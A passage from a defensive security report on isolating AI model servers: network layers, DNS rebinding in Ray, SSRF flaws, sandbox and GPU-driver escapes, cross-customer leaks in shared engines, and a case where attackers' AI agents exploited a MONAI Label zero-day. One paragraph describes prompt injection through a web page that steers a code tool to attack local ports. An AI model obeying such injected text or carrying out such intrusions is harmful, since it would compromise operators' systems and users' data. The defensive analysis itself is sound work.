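|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Anyone | Anyone | Anyone | Anyone | Anywhere |
| Localhost for the coordination socket | Anyone | Anyone | Programs in the same pod | Anyone | Anywhere |
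| Host firewall | Anyone | Anyone | Programs in the same pod | Any program in the cluster | Anywhere |
| Cluster network policy | Anyone | Anyone | Programs in the same pod | The engine's pods | Anywhere |
| Mutual TLS | Anyone | Anyone | Programs in the same pod | The engine's pods, with a certificate | Anywhere |
| Proxy with a login | Customers with a key | Programs in the engine's or the proxy's pod | Programs in the same pod | The engine's pods, with a certificate | Anywhere |
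| Limits on outgoing traffic | Customers with a key | Programs in the engine's or the proxy's pod | Programs in the same pod | The engine's pods, with a certificate | The other engine and the model store |

The administration address stays open to the internet until the company adds the proxy. An operator who set up only the firewall, the network policy and mutual TLS would protect both sockets, but strangers could still replace the model.

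The proxy also has to let chat requests through, including any that exploit a flaw in how the engine handles them. If the operator has turned on SGLang's custom logit processors, for example, a customer can send code in an ordinary generation request.

### Neighbours inside the network

Even with every measure in place, each engine still accepts messages from the other. An intruder who takes over one engine can use its certificate to send a harmful pickle to the other. Mutual TLS doesn't prevent this because it identifies the sending machine without checking who controls it.

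Certificates and tokens don't protect teams on a shared Ray cluster from each other, so Ray's documentation recommends separate clusters for work that needs isolation.

Attacks can sometimes come from inside the network, through a tool the operator installed. vLLM can connect a model to a demonstration tool that runs Python code the model writes. The code runs in a Docker container, but by default that container has no network isolation and may be able to reach the host's network, including PyTorch's unprotected ports. An attacker could hide instructions in a web page the model reads to try to make it write code that attacks those ports. The tool is off by default, and operators who need one can build a version with stricter isolation.

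### A browser can reach localhost

Before version 2.52.0, a malicious website could run commands through a copy of Ray that listened only on localhost. The developer only had to open the website, or see a malicious advertisement on another one, in Firefox or Safari. OSV's *GHSA-q279-jhrf-cc6v* (2025), a copy of the Ray project's advisory, describes this flaw, CVE-2025-62593.

Browsers normally stop a script on one website from controlling another, and they tell websites apart by name. In a DNS rebinding attack, the attacker points their website's name to the victim's own machine after the page has loaded. Because the name is the same, the browser lets the page's script exchange messages with any program listening there. For Ray, that was the jobs interface, which required no login.

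Ray's developers tried to block browsers by rejecting requests whose User-Agent began with "Mozilla", as it does in all common browsers. The User-Agent is a line that identifies the program making the request. In a code comment, the developers called this test "very weak", but they assumed that a script could not change the line. Scripts can change it in Firefox and Safari, and Chrome users were protected only because a bug in Chrome prevented the change.

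The official record, MITRE's *Ray is vulnerable to RCE via Safari & Firefox Browsers* (2025), gives the flaw a score of 9.4. Two days after its publication, CISA noted a demonstration of the attack but no real use. The Next Web's *CISA orders a three-day patch* reports that CISA added the flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog on 17 August 2026 and gave US federal agencies until 20 August to patch Ray or stop running it.

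The same technique can reach Ray clusters elsewhere on a company's private network. The browser on an employee's laptop is already behind the company's outer firewall, so the attacker doesn't have to get through it. A network policy that admits only the cluster's own machines would block the laptop, but it wouldn't protect a copy of Ray running on the laptop itself.

Upgrading fixes this particular flaw. Requiring a token adds protection because the attacker's page doesn't have it, but operators have to enable tokens themselves in version 2.52.0. Chrome has also begun restricting websites' access to local networks. The advisory still urges people to upgrade because browser makers have withdrawn a similar protection before.

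Other programs that listen on localhost without a login may have the same weakness. They can block rebinding attacks by checking the hostname in each request, which will be the attacker's domain instead of "localhost".

### The server as a go-between

An attacker who cannot reach an internal service directly may be able to make the engine contact it. SGLang's image and video server fetches any link a customer puts in a chat request without checking where it leads (CVE-2026-15974). The resulting request to the internal service comes from SGLang's address, so a firewall that allows traffic from SGLang will let it through.

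INCIBE's *CVE-2026-15974* (2026) gives the flaw a medium severity score of 6.5 and lists versions up to 0.5.15 as affected. On 30 July 2026, CERT/CC reported no patch, and as of 5 December operators should still treat the flaw as unpatched.

Wiz's *CVE-2026-15974* recommends accepting image links only from approved sites, filtering the server's outgoing traffic and giving its account as few permissions as possible. Outgoing filters can block a link to a database on another machine, but they can't stop an attacker from using the flaw to read SGLang's own files, because that involves no network connection. They may also miss a link to localhost, since that traffic never leaves the machine. Operators who can require customers to send the image itself could have the proxy reject every link, which would block all three attacks.

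vLLM had a similar flaw. According to OSV's *GHSA-3f6c-7fw2-ppm4*, it limited which local files a link could open but not which network addresses. The risk is much greater in systems such as llm-d, where many pods communicate over an internal network.

A check inside the engine can fail too. Vulners' *CVE-2026-25960 SSRF Protection Bypass in vLLM* describes a protection added in version 0.15.1 that attackers could bypass. The code that checked a link parsed it differently from the code that downloaded it, so a link could pass the check and still lead to a forbidden address. An outgoing filter outside the engine acts on the address the server tries to contact, so it doesn't depend on how vLLM parses the link.

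Engines differ in which links they fetch by default. vLLM fetches links from any domain unless the operator supplies a list of permitted ones, and it follows redirects, which can lead from a permitted site to a forbidden address. According to OpenVINO's *Security Considerations*, its model server blocks all image links until the operator names permitted domains, and it doesn't follow redirects unless the operator allows them.

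### Harmful files from a permitted site

The engine has to get its models from somewhere, and a firewall rule that allows outgoing connections to Hugging Face allows them to every repository there, including hostile ones. The connections are encrypted, so the firewall usually can't distinguish one repository from another.

Restricting network access may not stop an attack through SGLang's unsafe weight loader, CVE-2026-15976, if the server is allowed to connect to Hugging Face. The server may load a pickle from a repository there and run the code inside it. The code could then use the same access to upload stolen data to the attacker's own Hugging Face account.

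An internal model store, like the one in the example, closes this route. Staff download an exact revision of the model on a separate machine, check the files and copy them to the store, so the engine needs no internet access. This adds work for every new model. If the check misses hostile code, it still runs inside the network and can attack any service the engine is allowed to contact, though sending anything out would be harder.

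### How many servers are open to the internet?

*The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 11 September 2026) reports that researchers at Mysterium VPN found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints, only 2% of which required a login at the web-server level.

Mysterium VPN's researchers probably relied on an existing index of internet devices, as the company did for a count of home cameras in May (Paganini, *21,786 Home Cameras, No Password, No Warning*, 2026). Such an index typically records how a server answers a simple request. If they used one here, the 2% may miss servers that answer that request but require a login afterwards. For example, a vLLM server with an API key answers a health check without requiring the key, and many web applications show their own login page. The company also benefits when exposure looks alarming, because it sells VPN services, which can hide a server from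 the public internet.

A larger count comes from Censys, which scans every public address in IPv4, the older internet address system. Hinton (2026), in *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers Run A Release With A Critical*, reports that in July 2026 Censys found AI-related software open to the internet on 267,915 servers, up 63% from 164,088 the previous October. Censys sells tools for finding exposed systems, and it acknowledges that exposure doesn't prove a server is vulnerable.

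The two totals differ about sevenfold, most likely because the companies counted different software. Censys' count includes 113,926 servers running n8n, a program that automates office tasks and can connect them to AI models. It doesn't host models, but it stores passwords for the services it connects. Censys could read the version on 89% of the n8n servers, and 76% of those, or about 77,000, ran a release with at least one critical flaw. A patch could protect many of them.

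There is less academic evidence. *Revisiting and Expanding the IPv6 Periphery* (2026) examined devices at the edge of networks that use IPv6, the newer address system, and confirmed only one open copy of Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer. The researchers warn against concluding that exposure is rare on IPv6, because most of these devices are routers and gateways, and people seldom run models on a router.

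The study's method is more useful here than its count. An open port doesn't show which program is using it, since many unrelated programs use the same port numbers. The researchers counted a server only if its responses identified the software and gave evidence of a model.

Intruder sent the word "Hello" as a prompt to exposed Ollama servers that had a model available. A reply proves that a stranger can use the model without logging in. The company also found more than 90 exposed installations of chatbot-building software at organisations in sectors including government, marketing and finance. An attacker could have changed how these chatbots worked or read their users' data.

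Internet scans find only the servers that operators have left open, so they cannot show what share of all operators made this mistake. They also reveal almost nothing about network policies or mutual TLS inside a cluster, and those measures could be missing far more often than the scans suggest.

### When the platform sets the rules

Operators who set up each layer by hand can easily miss one. A platform can instead apply the restrictions whenever someone creates a cluster. Red Hat does this for Ray in OpenShift AI 3.0, its commercial platform for running AI software on Kubernetes. Red Hat offered an earlier form of this "controlled network environment", but version 3.0 builds it into KubeRay, which manages Ray clusters on Kubernetes.

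Every new Ray cluster on the platform automatically gets three protections. Network policies block connections from pods outside the cluster. Mutual TLS encrypts and authenticates the traffic between Ray's components, using certificates that the platform issues. Developers reach the dashboard through their existing OpenShift AI login.

Red Hat's defaults in OpenShift AI differ from Ray's own at the time, which left network isolation to operators and token authentication off. They block outsiders from a Ray cluster's jobs interface even if the engineer who creates the cluster doesn't know about the interface. The attackers in both ShadowRay campaigns depended on interfaces that required no login, so these defaults would probably have stopped them. Red Hat has not published figures on how many exposed clusters the change prevented.

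The protections apply to traffic between a Ray cluster and everything outside it. Developers who share a cluster can still run code that affects each other's work, and a job can still load a malicious model. The platform's rules also don't cover copies of Ray that developers run on their laptops, which is where CVE-2025-62593 caused harm. Red Hat has begun contributing its changes to the KubeRay project, which could eventually bring the same defaults to Ray users on other Kubernetes platforms.

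## How well does a sandbox hold a model server that has been taken over?

A sandbox can usually keep an intruder away from the rest of the machine, but not from what the model server needs for its own work. An attacker who can run any code inside the serving engine's process can read the process's memory, use its open connections and ask the operating system for anything the engine's account is allowed to have. Each layer of a sandbox removes some of these options, but the server still shares something with the other programs on the machine.

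### What each layer takes away

The simplest layer is to run the engine under an ordinary user account. Without root privileges, the engine cannot read other accounts' private files, stop their programs or change the system's settings.

Making the engine's program files read-only prevents the intruder from altering them to get back in after a restart. The intruder can still run code that stays in memory. Engines also need some writable space, such as vLLM's cache directories, and vLLM loads files from those directories without checking them. An operator should therefore empty those directories before restarting a server after a break-in.

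Linux divides root's powers into capabilities, such as the power to mount disks or change network settings. An operator can remove these from a process so that it cannot use them even when it runs as root.

Programs request files, memory and network connections from the kernel, the core of the operating system, through system calls. A system-call filter blocks the calls a program doesn't need, so an attacker can't use them to reach flaws in the kernel. It can't stop an attack that uses only permitted calls. *Dirty Frag*, a forum post about a kernel flaw of that name, describes a test in a container with a filter switched on, where an ordinary user became root in under two seconds. The filter failed to stop the attack, though the files the testers then read don't prove that they controlled the host.

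A container gives programs their own view of files, processes and the network, but all containers on a machine share its kernel and page cache, which holds copies of recently read files in memory. A kernel flaw called Copy Fail let an ordinary program change those copies four bytes at a time. According to E2B, a company that sells sandboxes, a change made in one container could affect others on the same host, while the file on disk still looked normal. In June 2026, iThome's *容器逃逸*, a news page on container escapes, reported a CISA warning that attackers were exploiting a Linux kernel flaw published four years earlier.

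gVisor puts a second kernel, which runs as an ordinary program, between the container and the host. It handles the container's system calls itself and makes only a limited set of its own calls to the host. An attacker normally has to break gVisor first and then find a host flaw that those few calls can reach.

Kata Containers and Firecracker use small virtual machines, each with its own kernel, so an intruder who takes over one of those kernels controls that virtual machine, not the host. *Securing Operating Systems Through Fine-grained Kernel Access Limitation for IoT Systems* (2025) rates gVisor's isolation as weaker than Kata's because the host still handles some system calls. But *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) compares five products on measures including information leakage, past flaws and patching speed, and argues that no single measure is enough to judge them.

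| Layer | What an intruder loses | What the server still shares with its neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Unprivileged user | Other accounts' private files and processes | The kernel, the network and files open to every account |
| Read-only files | A lasting change to the engine's programs | The same as before |
| Dropped capabilities | Root's special powers | The same as before |
| System-call filter | Kernel flaws behind blocked calls | The kernel code behind permitted calls |
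| Container | Sight of other containers' files and processes | The whole kernel, including its page cache |
| gVisor | Direct use of most of the host's kernel | The host kernel code that gVisor itself calls, and the GPU driver |
| Small virtual machine | The host's kernel, except through the virtual machine's devices | The software that runs virtual machines, the host's network code and the hardware |
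| Dedicated physical host | Neighbours on the same machine | The network, storage and management systems |

### When the virtual machine leaks

Virtual machines offer strong isolation, but in 2026 a researcher read a host's memory from inside one without finding a flaw in the virtual machine software. The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) describes an attack on the cloud company Vercel, which runs each customer's code in a separate Firecracker machine. Code inside a sandbox could send specially made network packets and get back about 32 bytes of the host's memory with each one. Vercel confirmed that the attack worked on its live service.

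The flaw, CVE-2026-99999, was in the network code of the host's kernel. The researcher also used it to crash a host and take one over on his own machines, but he did not try either on a real cloud service. As of 15 October, nobody had reported a real attack, and Linux's developers had accepted a fix that its author described as a defence-in-depth measure.

Sandboxes have had security flaws too. NVD's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026) describes a memory error that let a root user inside a Firecracker virtual machine crash Firecracker or, under further conditions, possibly run code on the host. Versions 1.14.4 and 1.15.1 fixed it. In August 2026, Nvidia patched an escape flaw with a severity score of 9.9 in its OpenShell sandbox software, according to Security NEXT's *NVIDIA「NemoClaw」「OpenShell」に複数脆弱性* (2026). Operators who add a sandbox because the engine has no patch therefore have to keep the sandbox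 and the host kernel patched.

An intruder may not need to break the sandbox itself. Vercel warns that code in a virtual machine can get out through a single overlooked network path, so limits on outgoing traffic still matter.

### Why GPUs make isolation harder

Most sandboxes keep untrusted code away from the host's kernel. A model server needs the GPU, and the GPU's driver is a large program that runs inside that kernel. To give a container access to the GPU, the operator has to pass through the device files that carry commands to the driver. An intruder who has taken over the server can then send commands to the driver too.

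gVisor's *GPU Support* explains how its developers handle this. gVisor passes the commands it supports straight to Nvidia's driver on the host and blocks the rest. This still protects the host from flaws elsewhere in the kernel and in the driver features that gVisor blocks. But gVisor's developers say it is "much less effective" against flaws in the driver itself, and it adds no hardware isolation. They advise operators to update the driver promptly. That can be awkward, because each gVisor release supports only certain driver versions, so operators may have to wait for a gVisor release that supports the patched driver.

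On 30 September 2026, Nvidia disclosed 98 flaws in its GPU driver, 63 of them rated high severity, according to Security NEXT's *NVIDIA製GPU関連ソフトに脆弱性* (2026). In *I Looked at the GPU Stack at KubeCon*, Edera complains that clusters load Nvidia's driver modules on every machine, even those that never run GPU work. Edera sells isolation software, but its complaint suggests a simple precaution of installing the driver only where it is needed.

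On 6 December 2026, the South Korean cloud provider NHN Cloud disclosed that intruders had exploited Nvidia driver flaws to break into containers at its Gwangju data centre. ThreatRoundup's *NVIDIA Driver Bugs Opened the Door to NHN Cloud's Hypervisor* (2026) reports that the intruders also compromised a hypervisor, the software that keeps customers' virtual machines apart. Sina's *英伟达GPU，被曝存在安全漏洞* (2026) dates the first attempt to 29 November.

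NHN Cloud has not identified the driver version or the flaws, as KBY Technologies' *NHN Cloud Nvidia GPU Driver Breach* (2026) points out. Other operators therefore can't tell whether the September patches would have protected them. As of 7 December, NHN Cloud had not confirmed any theft of personal data, although some customers' servers had communicated with outside addresses.

A virtual machine helps more if it has a whole GPU to itself, because the driver then runs in the virtual machine's own kernel. An attacker who exploits the driver gains control of that kernel but still has to escape to the host. However, small virtual machines have limited GPU support. Firecracker stays small by offering only a few simple devices, and for most of its history it did not support GPUs. Kata can pass a GPU through to the virtual machine if the operator pairs it with more full-featured virtual machine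 software such as QEMU. The GPU then reads and writes the virtual machine's memory directly, so the host usually has to reserve all of that memory, and operators can fit fewer virtual machines on each host.

### Sharing one GPU

Giving every customer a whole GPU is expensive, so some operators split one GPU among several customers. Nvidia's Multi-Instance GPU feature does this in hardware, but only on high-end data-centre models, according to *GPU-Virt-Bench* (VG and PS, 2025). On other GPUs, operators have to rely on software to keep users apart. gVisor doesn't support the device files that mainly serve Multi-Instance GPU, so operators may not be able to use the two together.

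GPU memory can also carry data from one user to the next. An engine often reuses a finished request's cache blocks without clearing them, because the next request should overwrite them before reading them. A bug that reads a block too early could let old data affect a new answer. When an operator moves a whole GPU from one customer to another, it is more cautious to reset it first than to rely on the driver to clear everything.

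A Rowhammer attack may let a program change memory that belongs to someone else, by accessing one row of memory cells so often that bits in neighbouring rows flip. The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) reports that researchers at the University of Toronto used this to gain root access to a host from ordinary GPU code. Nvidia had recommended error correction as a defence, but error correction repairs only one flipped bit in each small chunk of memory and can treat three flips as one.

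The attack is slow and easy to notice. In a day of testing with error correction on, one RTX A6000 produced 11 errors that the card detected but could not repair, and each one stopped every program on the card. The researchers advise operators to watch the error counters and avoid sharing GPUs between customers. They tested four workstation cards, so their results don't show whether data-centre GPUs, many of which use a different type of memory, have the same weakness.

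### Escapes through Nvidia's Container Toolkit

Before a container can use an Nvidia GPU, a program on the host has to place the GPU's device files and driver libraries inside the container. Nvidia's Container Toolkit does this with root privileges, so a flaw in the toolkit can give a container access to the host.

| Flaw | Cause | Affected versions | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-0132 | The toolkit checked something and used it later, and a crafted container image could exploit the gap | Up to 1.16.1 | The first fix was incomplete, and Nvidia had to repair the flaw again (CVE-2025-23359) |
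| CVE-2025-23266 | The toolkit mishandled hooks, small programs that run on the host while a container starts | Up to 1.17.7 | Version 1.17.8 |
| CVE-2026-24260 | Another gap between a check and its use | Up to 1.19.0 | Version 1.19.1 |

According to AVID, a database of AI vulnerabilities, the 2024 flaw did not affect operators who used CDI, a newer way to describe devices to containers. The incomplete repair left a flaw that SystemTek's notice describes in almost the same words as the original.

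The 2025 flaw has a score of 9.0, and Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-29902* (2025) warns that it could give an attacker root access to the host. According to BeyondMachines, operators who could not upgrade immediately could disable the vulnerable hook.

Nvidia disclosed the newest flaw on 1 July 2026. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026) gives it a severity score of 8.5 and lists GPU Operator, Nvidia's tool for managing GPUs in Kubernetes, as also affected up to version 26.3.1. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* offers no workaround that meets the company's standards, so upgrading is the main remedy.

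The 2024 attack required a crafted container image. An intruder inside a running engine normally can't start a new container, so they could not have used the attack directly, but they could have used it with a stolen credential that let them start containers in the cluster. Platforms that run customers' images face a greater risk, because any customer can supply a hostile one.

### What isolation costs in speed

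gVisor's developers describe its effect on GPU-heavy work as negligible, because it forwards commands with little processing, but their GPU guide gives no measurements. *Caging the Agents* (2026) measured gVisor with AI agents in healthcare. It added 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection and about 20% to 40% to the time for reading files in sequence. Those agents called models hosted elsewhere, so the study doesn't show how gVisor affects a GPU server.

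A model server reads most of its data once, at startup. If loading 140 GB of weights normally takes 70 seconds, a slowdown of 20% to 40% adds 14 to 28 seconds. The delay matters to an operator who starts new servers whenever traffic rises, but hardly matters if the servers run for weeks.

Researchers have also tried to confine the GPU driver itself. Metzger, Markettos and colleagues (2025) did this with CHERI, processor hardware that divides software into compartments. It slowed general GPU computing by 6% on average and 36.6% in the worst case, compared with a worst-case slowdown of 48.2% using ordinary memory separation. Few operators can use the CHERI version today because it needs special processors.

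### Customers who share one engine

All these layers surround the engine, but one engine often serves many customers at once. Their prompts and cached results are all inside the same sandbox, so an intruder can reach them without escaping.

In *Here is a GIFT*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this with an old remote code execution flaw in vLLM. After taking over the engine, they changed the function that looks up each request's cache blocks so that it always returned the first request's blocks. Two test users, Alice and Bob, then introduced themselves to the model at the same time, and Bob's answer began "Hello, Alice!". The theft happened entirely on the GPU, through the engine's normal calculations, so a tool that watches for suspicious files or connections would probably have missed it.

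The GIFT defence is possible because the engine mainly controls where data goes and doesn't need to read it. Customers encrypt their prompts with their own keys. The engine schedules the encrypted data, and a small trusted monitor in a separate virtual machine decrypts it just before it goes to the GPU. The monitor runs only approved GPU programs and records which customer owns each region of GPU memory. It blocks calculations that would mix two customers' data, and it encrypts the results before returning them to the engine.

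GIFT reduced vLLM's throughput by at most 5%. A version that also protects data from the cloud provider through confidential computing, a form of hardware protection, reduced it by up to 7%, or 10.7% with speculative decoding. Shi and colleagues attribute the larger figure mostly to extra communication between the processor and the GPU. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) cites earlier research that also found these transfers to be an important source of delay.

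Unlike NEAR AI's set-up, GIFT leaves the engine outside the protected area, and only the monitor has to be trusted. The monitor has 5,600 lines of code, compared with vLLM's 146,000. GIFT is still a research system, and customers would need software that splits their text into tokens and encrypts it. It also does not prevent crashes, wrong answers or leaks through timing.

### What the GRIEF study found

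Customers can also affect each other when nobody has taken over the engine. Zhao and colleagues looked for such faults in vLLM and SGLang with a testing tool called GRIEF. It changes the timing of valid requests, cancels some, disconnects others, or joins parts of two series of requests.

If an answer changes or a request stalls, GRIEF replays the series to see whether the problem recurs. For a changed answer, it also compares the model's probabilities for the old and new tokens, and treats the difference as harmless variation if they are nearly equal. The researchers ran the tool for eight hours on each engine, mostly with a very small model.

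Zhao and colleagues count 15 potential vulnerabilities, but their breakdown covers only 13:

| Kind of fault | vLLM | SGLang | Confirmed by developers | Effect on other customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted shared data | 5 | 2 | 7 | Wrong answers |
| Severe slowdown | 2 | 2 | 2 | Little or no service while it lasts |
| Crash or stall | 1 | 1 | 1 | Loss of service for everyone |

The evidence for the slowdown in vLLM is strong. Before the test attack, half of 3,618 ordinary requests got their first token within 12.1 milliseconds. A single client then sent unusual but valid requests one at a time for 47 minutes, and only 16 of the other clients' requests got a first token. Service returned to normal once that client stopped.

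The SGLang server crashed when a particular mix of valid requests made the engine lose track of which LoRA adapters it had loaded. GRIEF found this crash in about two minutes, and replaying the requests crashed a fresh server in about ten seconds.

The main example of corrupted data in vLLM, CVE-2026-7141, is in dispute. The person who reported it claimed in VulDB's *Submit #801297* (2026) that one user's text could appear word for word in another's answer. GCVE (2026) has marked the flaw as disputed since at least 25 August and notes that the proposed patch did not fix the problem. It quotes a third party who suggests a harmless cause. vLLM groups requests that arrive together, and different groupings can change how the GPU rounds numbers and so change an answer.

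The study's results don't settle whether the wrong answers came from leaked text or from how requests were grouped. Grouping seems less likely because GRIEF is designed to dismiss small rounding differences, and the answers stayed the same when the researchers ran a harmless request alongside. But the wrong answer was the same whatever text the interfering request contained, which fits grouping and counts against leaked text. In one example, the model left a number out of the victim's own arithmetic problem and answered 63 instead of 87, without copying anything from the other customer. Repeating the tests with vLLM's setting for consistent results across groupings would help to show which explanation is right.

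A sandbox would not have prevented any of these faults, because they came from requests the engine is supposed to accept. Customers who need firm separation from other customers need their own engines.

### Limiting what the process holds

An intruder in the engine can copy the weights and read current prompts because the engine has to use both. Blocking outgoing connections makes theft harder, but the intruder can still hide data in the answers the server sends to customers. If a proxy limits each answer to 10 KB, copying 140 GB of weights this way would take 14 million answers, but a password or a customer's prompt would fit in one.

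Credentials are different, because the engine often doesn't need the ones it holds. It may have a key to cloud storage because it downloaded the weights at startup, or a token for the cluster because Kubernetes supplied one by default. An operator can remove the cluster token and have a separate program download the weights, put them in a read-only folder and exit before the engine starts. A proxy can check customers' API keys and pass only an account number to the engine.

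If the engine needs a credential, it should be short-lived and limited in what it allows. The engine can ask an identity service for a key that expires after, say, 15 minutes and allows reading only one folder, instead of storing a permanent key. An intruder who copies the key can use it elsewhere only until it expires. But while they remain in the engine, they can keep requesting new ones, so limiting what the key allows matters as much as the expiry time.

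Operators can split the server into single-purpose workers, each with its own account and only the access it needs. One worker could fetch customers' images from the internet without access to the weights, another could run tools, and a third could run the model with access to the weights but not the internet. The workers should exchange plain data instead of pickle. Regularly replacing workers with clean copies removes an intruder who has no other foothold, but the same flaw may let them back in.

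### One deployment, layer by layer

Suppose the chatbot company from the network example serves a model with 70 billion parameters, which takes up 140 GB at two bytes per parameter. The company's engine holds a permanent key to all of its cloud storage, and a document-search service on the same machine has a database password. An attacker takes over the engine through a flaw in how it handles chat requests. The table shows what the attacker holds as the company strengthens the isolation. Rows two to six each include the useful parts of the rows above.

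| Arrangement | Weights and prompts | Storage key | Search service's password |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engine runs as root on the host | All | Yes | Yes |
| Unprivileged user, read-only files, no capabilities | All | Yes | Only with a kernel or driver flaw, or if the file is open to every account |
| Container with a system-call filter | All | Yes | Only with a flaw in the driver or in kernel code the filter leaves open |
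| gVisor | All | Yes | Only with a driver flaw that gVisor doesn't block, or an escape from gVisor |
| Virtual machine with its own GPU | All | Yes | Only with an escape from the virtual machine |
| Dedicated physical host | All | Yes | Only by attacking the search service over the network |
| Separate program downloads the weights | All | No | As above |
| Separate engine for each customer | The weights and one customer's prompts | No | As above |

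The search service is better protected in each row from the second to the sixth, but the attacker has the storage key in all of them. If the search service keeps a copy of its data in that storage, the attacker can read the copy without escaping the sandbox. Moving the download to a separate program is much cheaper than buying a dedicated host, so the company should probably do that first.

Giving each customer a separate engine is the most expensive step. Ten customers would need ten copies of the weights, which would take 1.4 TB of GPU memory, not counting caches. The company might reserve separate engines for customers with very sensitive data and let the others share one.

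## How do operators decide what to restrict, switch off or retire?

Few operators can apply every possible restriction, and most restrictions limit what people can do with the server. Six questions help operators decide which restrictions are worthwhile. They can answer the first few in minutes by checking their own servers, and those answers often make the harder questions unnecessary.

### Six questions in order

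Operators should first check the running server's settings to see whether the affected feature is on, because a copied start command may have turned on a feature that nobody wanted. A missing setting can also create the danger. Two of the SGLang flaws in CERT/CC's July notice, the leaks of weights and keys, affect only servers without an ordinary API key. If the feature is off, operators can record that and move on, but they should check again after every upgrade.

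If the feature is on, the operator checks who can reach it. The most reliable way is to try connecting from places where an attacker might be, such as the internet, the office network and another container in the same cluster.

Operators next consider whose data or code enters the feature. A server that only staff can reach may still process a stranger's file, as SGLang did with hostile chat templates, so operators have to trace each input back to whoever wrote it.

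The operator then lists what the process can access, including files, credentials and other machines. A permanent key to the company's cloud storage is worth removing whatever the operator decides about the feature, because the next flaw would expose it too.

The fifth question is whether attackers are using the flaw. Evidence of attacks is a reason to act immediately, but operators shouldn't wait for it, because attacks can start quickly and go unreported for months. Attackers used the LMDeploy flaw within 13 hours of its appearance in GitHub's main database.

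Finally, the operator works out how much disruption a restriction would cause. Access logs can show how many requests used the feature last month and which customers sent them. If nobody used it, switching it off would disrupt almost nothing, so the operator doesn't need to estimate the risk.

### How AI agents broke into a MONAI Label server

MONAI Label is an open-source server that research teams use to label medical scans and train imaging models. In September 2026, attackers' AI agents found and exploited a flaw in it that its developers did not know about (a zero-day).

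The flaw, CVE-2026-133968, was in the code that stores uploads. The server used a name supplied by the sender to decide where to save a file, and didn't check that the file would stay inside the storage folder. An outsider could therefore write a file anywhere the server's account could write. According to Suriq's *MONAI Label CVE-2026-133968* (2026), this could let an attacker replace the program's code or add a key for logging in to the machine. MONAI Label requires no login by default, and even with logins turned on, an ordinary annotator's account was enough for the attack. Intruder's *CVE-2026-133968* (2026) lists a severity score of 9.8.

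Amazon's threat researchers discovered the attack because the attackers, like many of their victims, had left a server open to the internet without a login. Constantin (2026) reports in *Hackers' AI agents found a zero-day in 11 minutes, Amazon says* that Amazon found this control server on 10 September. It contained the full history of the agents' prompts and output, which is much better evidence than investigators usually get from a victim's logs.

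The agents ran on Cairn, an open-source program for penetration testing, which means attacking a company's defences at its request to find weaknesses. The operator gave them the addresses of university servers in East Asia and the goal "obtain shell access", the ability to run commands. The agents chose their own methods. The campaign began on 8 September and lasted about two days.

Most of the attempts failed. At one university, the agents worked on a Redis database for about 16 hours, taking 148 steps, without getting in. On a GPU server at another university, they tried more than 30,000 combinations of usernames and passwords, and none worked.

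On the MONAI Label server, the agents mapped the program's functions, found the upload feature and tested whether they could make it save a file in the wrong place. They were writing files to the server about 11 minutes after they began mapping. Full control took longer; according to The Hacker News' *Attackers' AI Agents Found a Zero-Day in Medical-Imaging Software* (2026), the agents gained root access in a separate session by planting a file that the server later ran.

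After the agents had found the flaw, the operator stepped in and gave them a connection into a second university's network, which ran the same software. According to The Hacker News' *Hackers Exploit N-able MailAssure Flaw While AI Agents Exploit MONAI Label Zero-Day* (2026), the operator also told them to attack other machines there. Amazon believes that attackers had used the same flaw to enter this network but has not confirmed it. It links the campaign to China with moderate confidence, based on the language of the prompts, the time settings and the choice of targets, but does not name a group or a government.

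The same agents failed against a server that required a password but succeeded against one that didn't require one by default. One campaign isn't enough evidence to show how well passwords protect against AI agents in general. But a research group that had checked who could reach its MONAI Label server and blocked outside access would have stopped this attack without knowing about the flaw.

### When could operators install a fix?

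Reports differed on whether MONAI Label had a patch. *Cairn AI agents found a MONAI Label zero-day on their own* (Ferris, 2026) reported on 20 November that the developers had patched the flaw on 18 November. A day later, The Hacker News reported that there was no fixed version to install. By 25 November, *CVE-2026-133968 AI Agent Zero-Day, Drupal, Rackspace* (Bailey, 2026) described the flaw as fixed in version 0.8.6.

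The confusion arose because the developers corrected the source code a month before they released a version that contained the correction:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Could operators install a fix? |
|---|---|---|
| 8 September | The attack campaign begins | No |
| 19 October | The developers add a fix to the source code | Only by building the program from source |
| 18 November | The developers publish an advisory, which names no fixed version | Only from source |
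| 20 November | Amazon's report and the CVE record appear | Only from source |
| 22 November | The developers release version 0.8.6 | Yes |
| 23 November | CISA adds the flaw to the KEV catalog | Yes |
| 25 November | Version 0.8.8 closes two more critical flaws | Yes |
| 26 November | Deadline for US federal agencies | Yes |

Ferris gives the date of the advisory, not of a patch. The Hacker News report was correct on 21 November but out of date the next day.

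The fix was public for 34 days before an ordinary user could install it. For the first 30 of those days, operators had no advisory saying they needed it, although anyone following the code could have noticed the change and worked out the flaw. An operator who reads that a flaw is "fixed" should look for a version number and check that the version is available to download.

### What SSVC recommends

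SSVC, or Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization, is a decision tree that CERT/CC developed to help organisations decide how urgently to deal with a flaw. CERT/CC's own tree for operators takes into account how exposed their system is, and its four outcomes range from "defer" to "immediate". CISA (2022) published a widely used variant, which has four inputs:

- **Exploitation:** whether attackers are using the flaw, a public demonstration exists, or there is no evidence of either
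- **Automation:** whether an attacker could reliably automate every step, from finding targets to exploiting them
- **Technical impact:** whether the attacker gains partial or total control of the software
- **Mission and well-being:** whether a takeover would have a low, medium or high impact on essential work and on people

The last input is high if the software is essential to an organisation's mission or if the harm could be irreversible. It is low only if both the software's role and the possible harm are minimal.

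CISA's tree also has four outcomes. "Track" means that no action is needed beyond the normal update schedule, and "Track*" adds closer monitoring. "Attend" calls for supervisors' attention and a faster fix. "Act" involves the organisation's leaders and calls for a fix as soon as possible.

Many of the worst flaws in model-hosting software give an attacker total control and are easy to automate. For these, the tree gives the following results:

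| Exploitation | Low impact on mission and well-being | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence | Track | Track | Attend |
| Public demonstration | Track | Track* | Attend |
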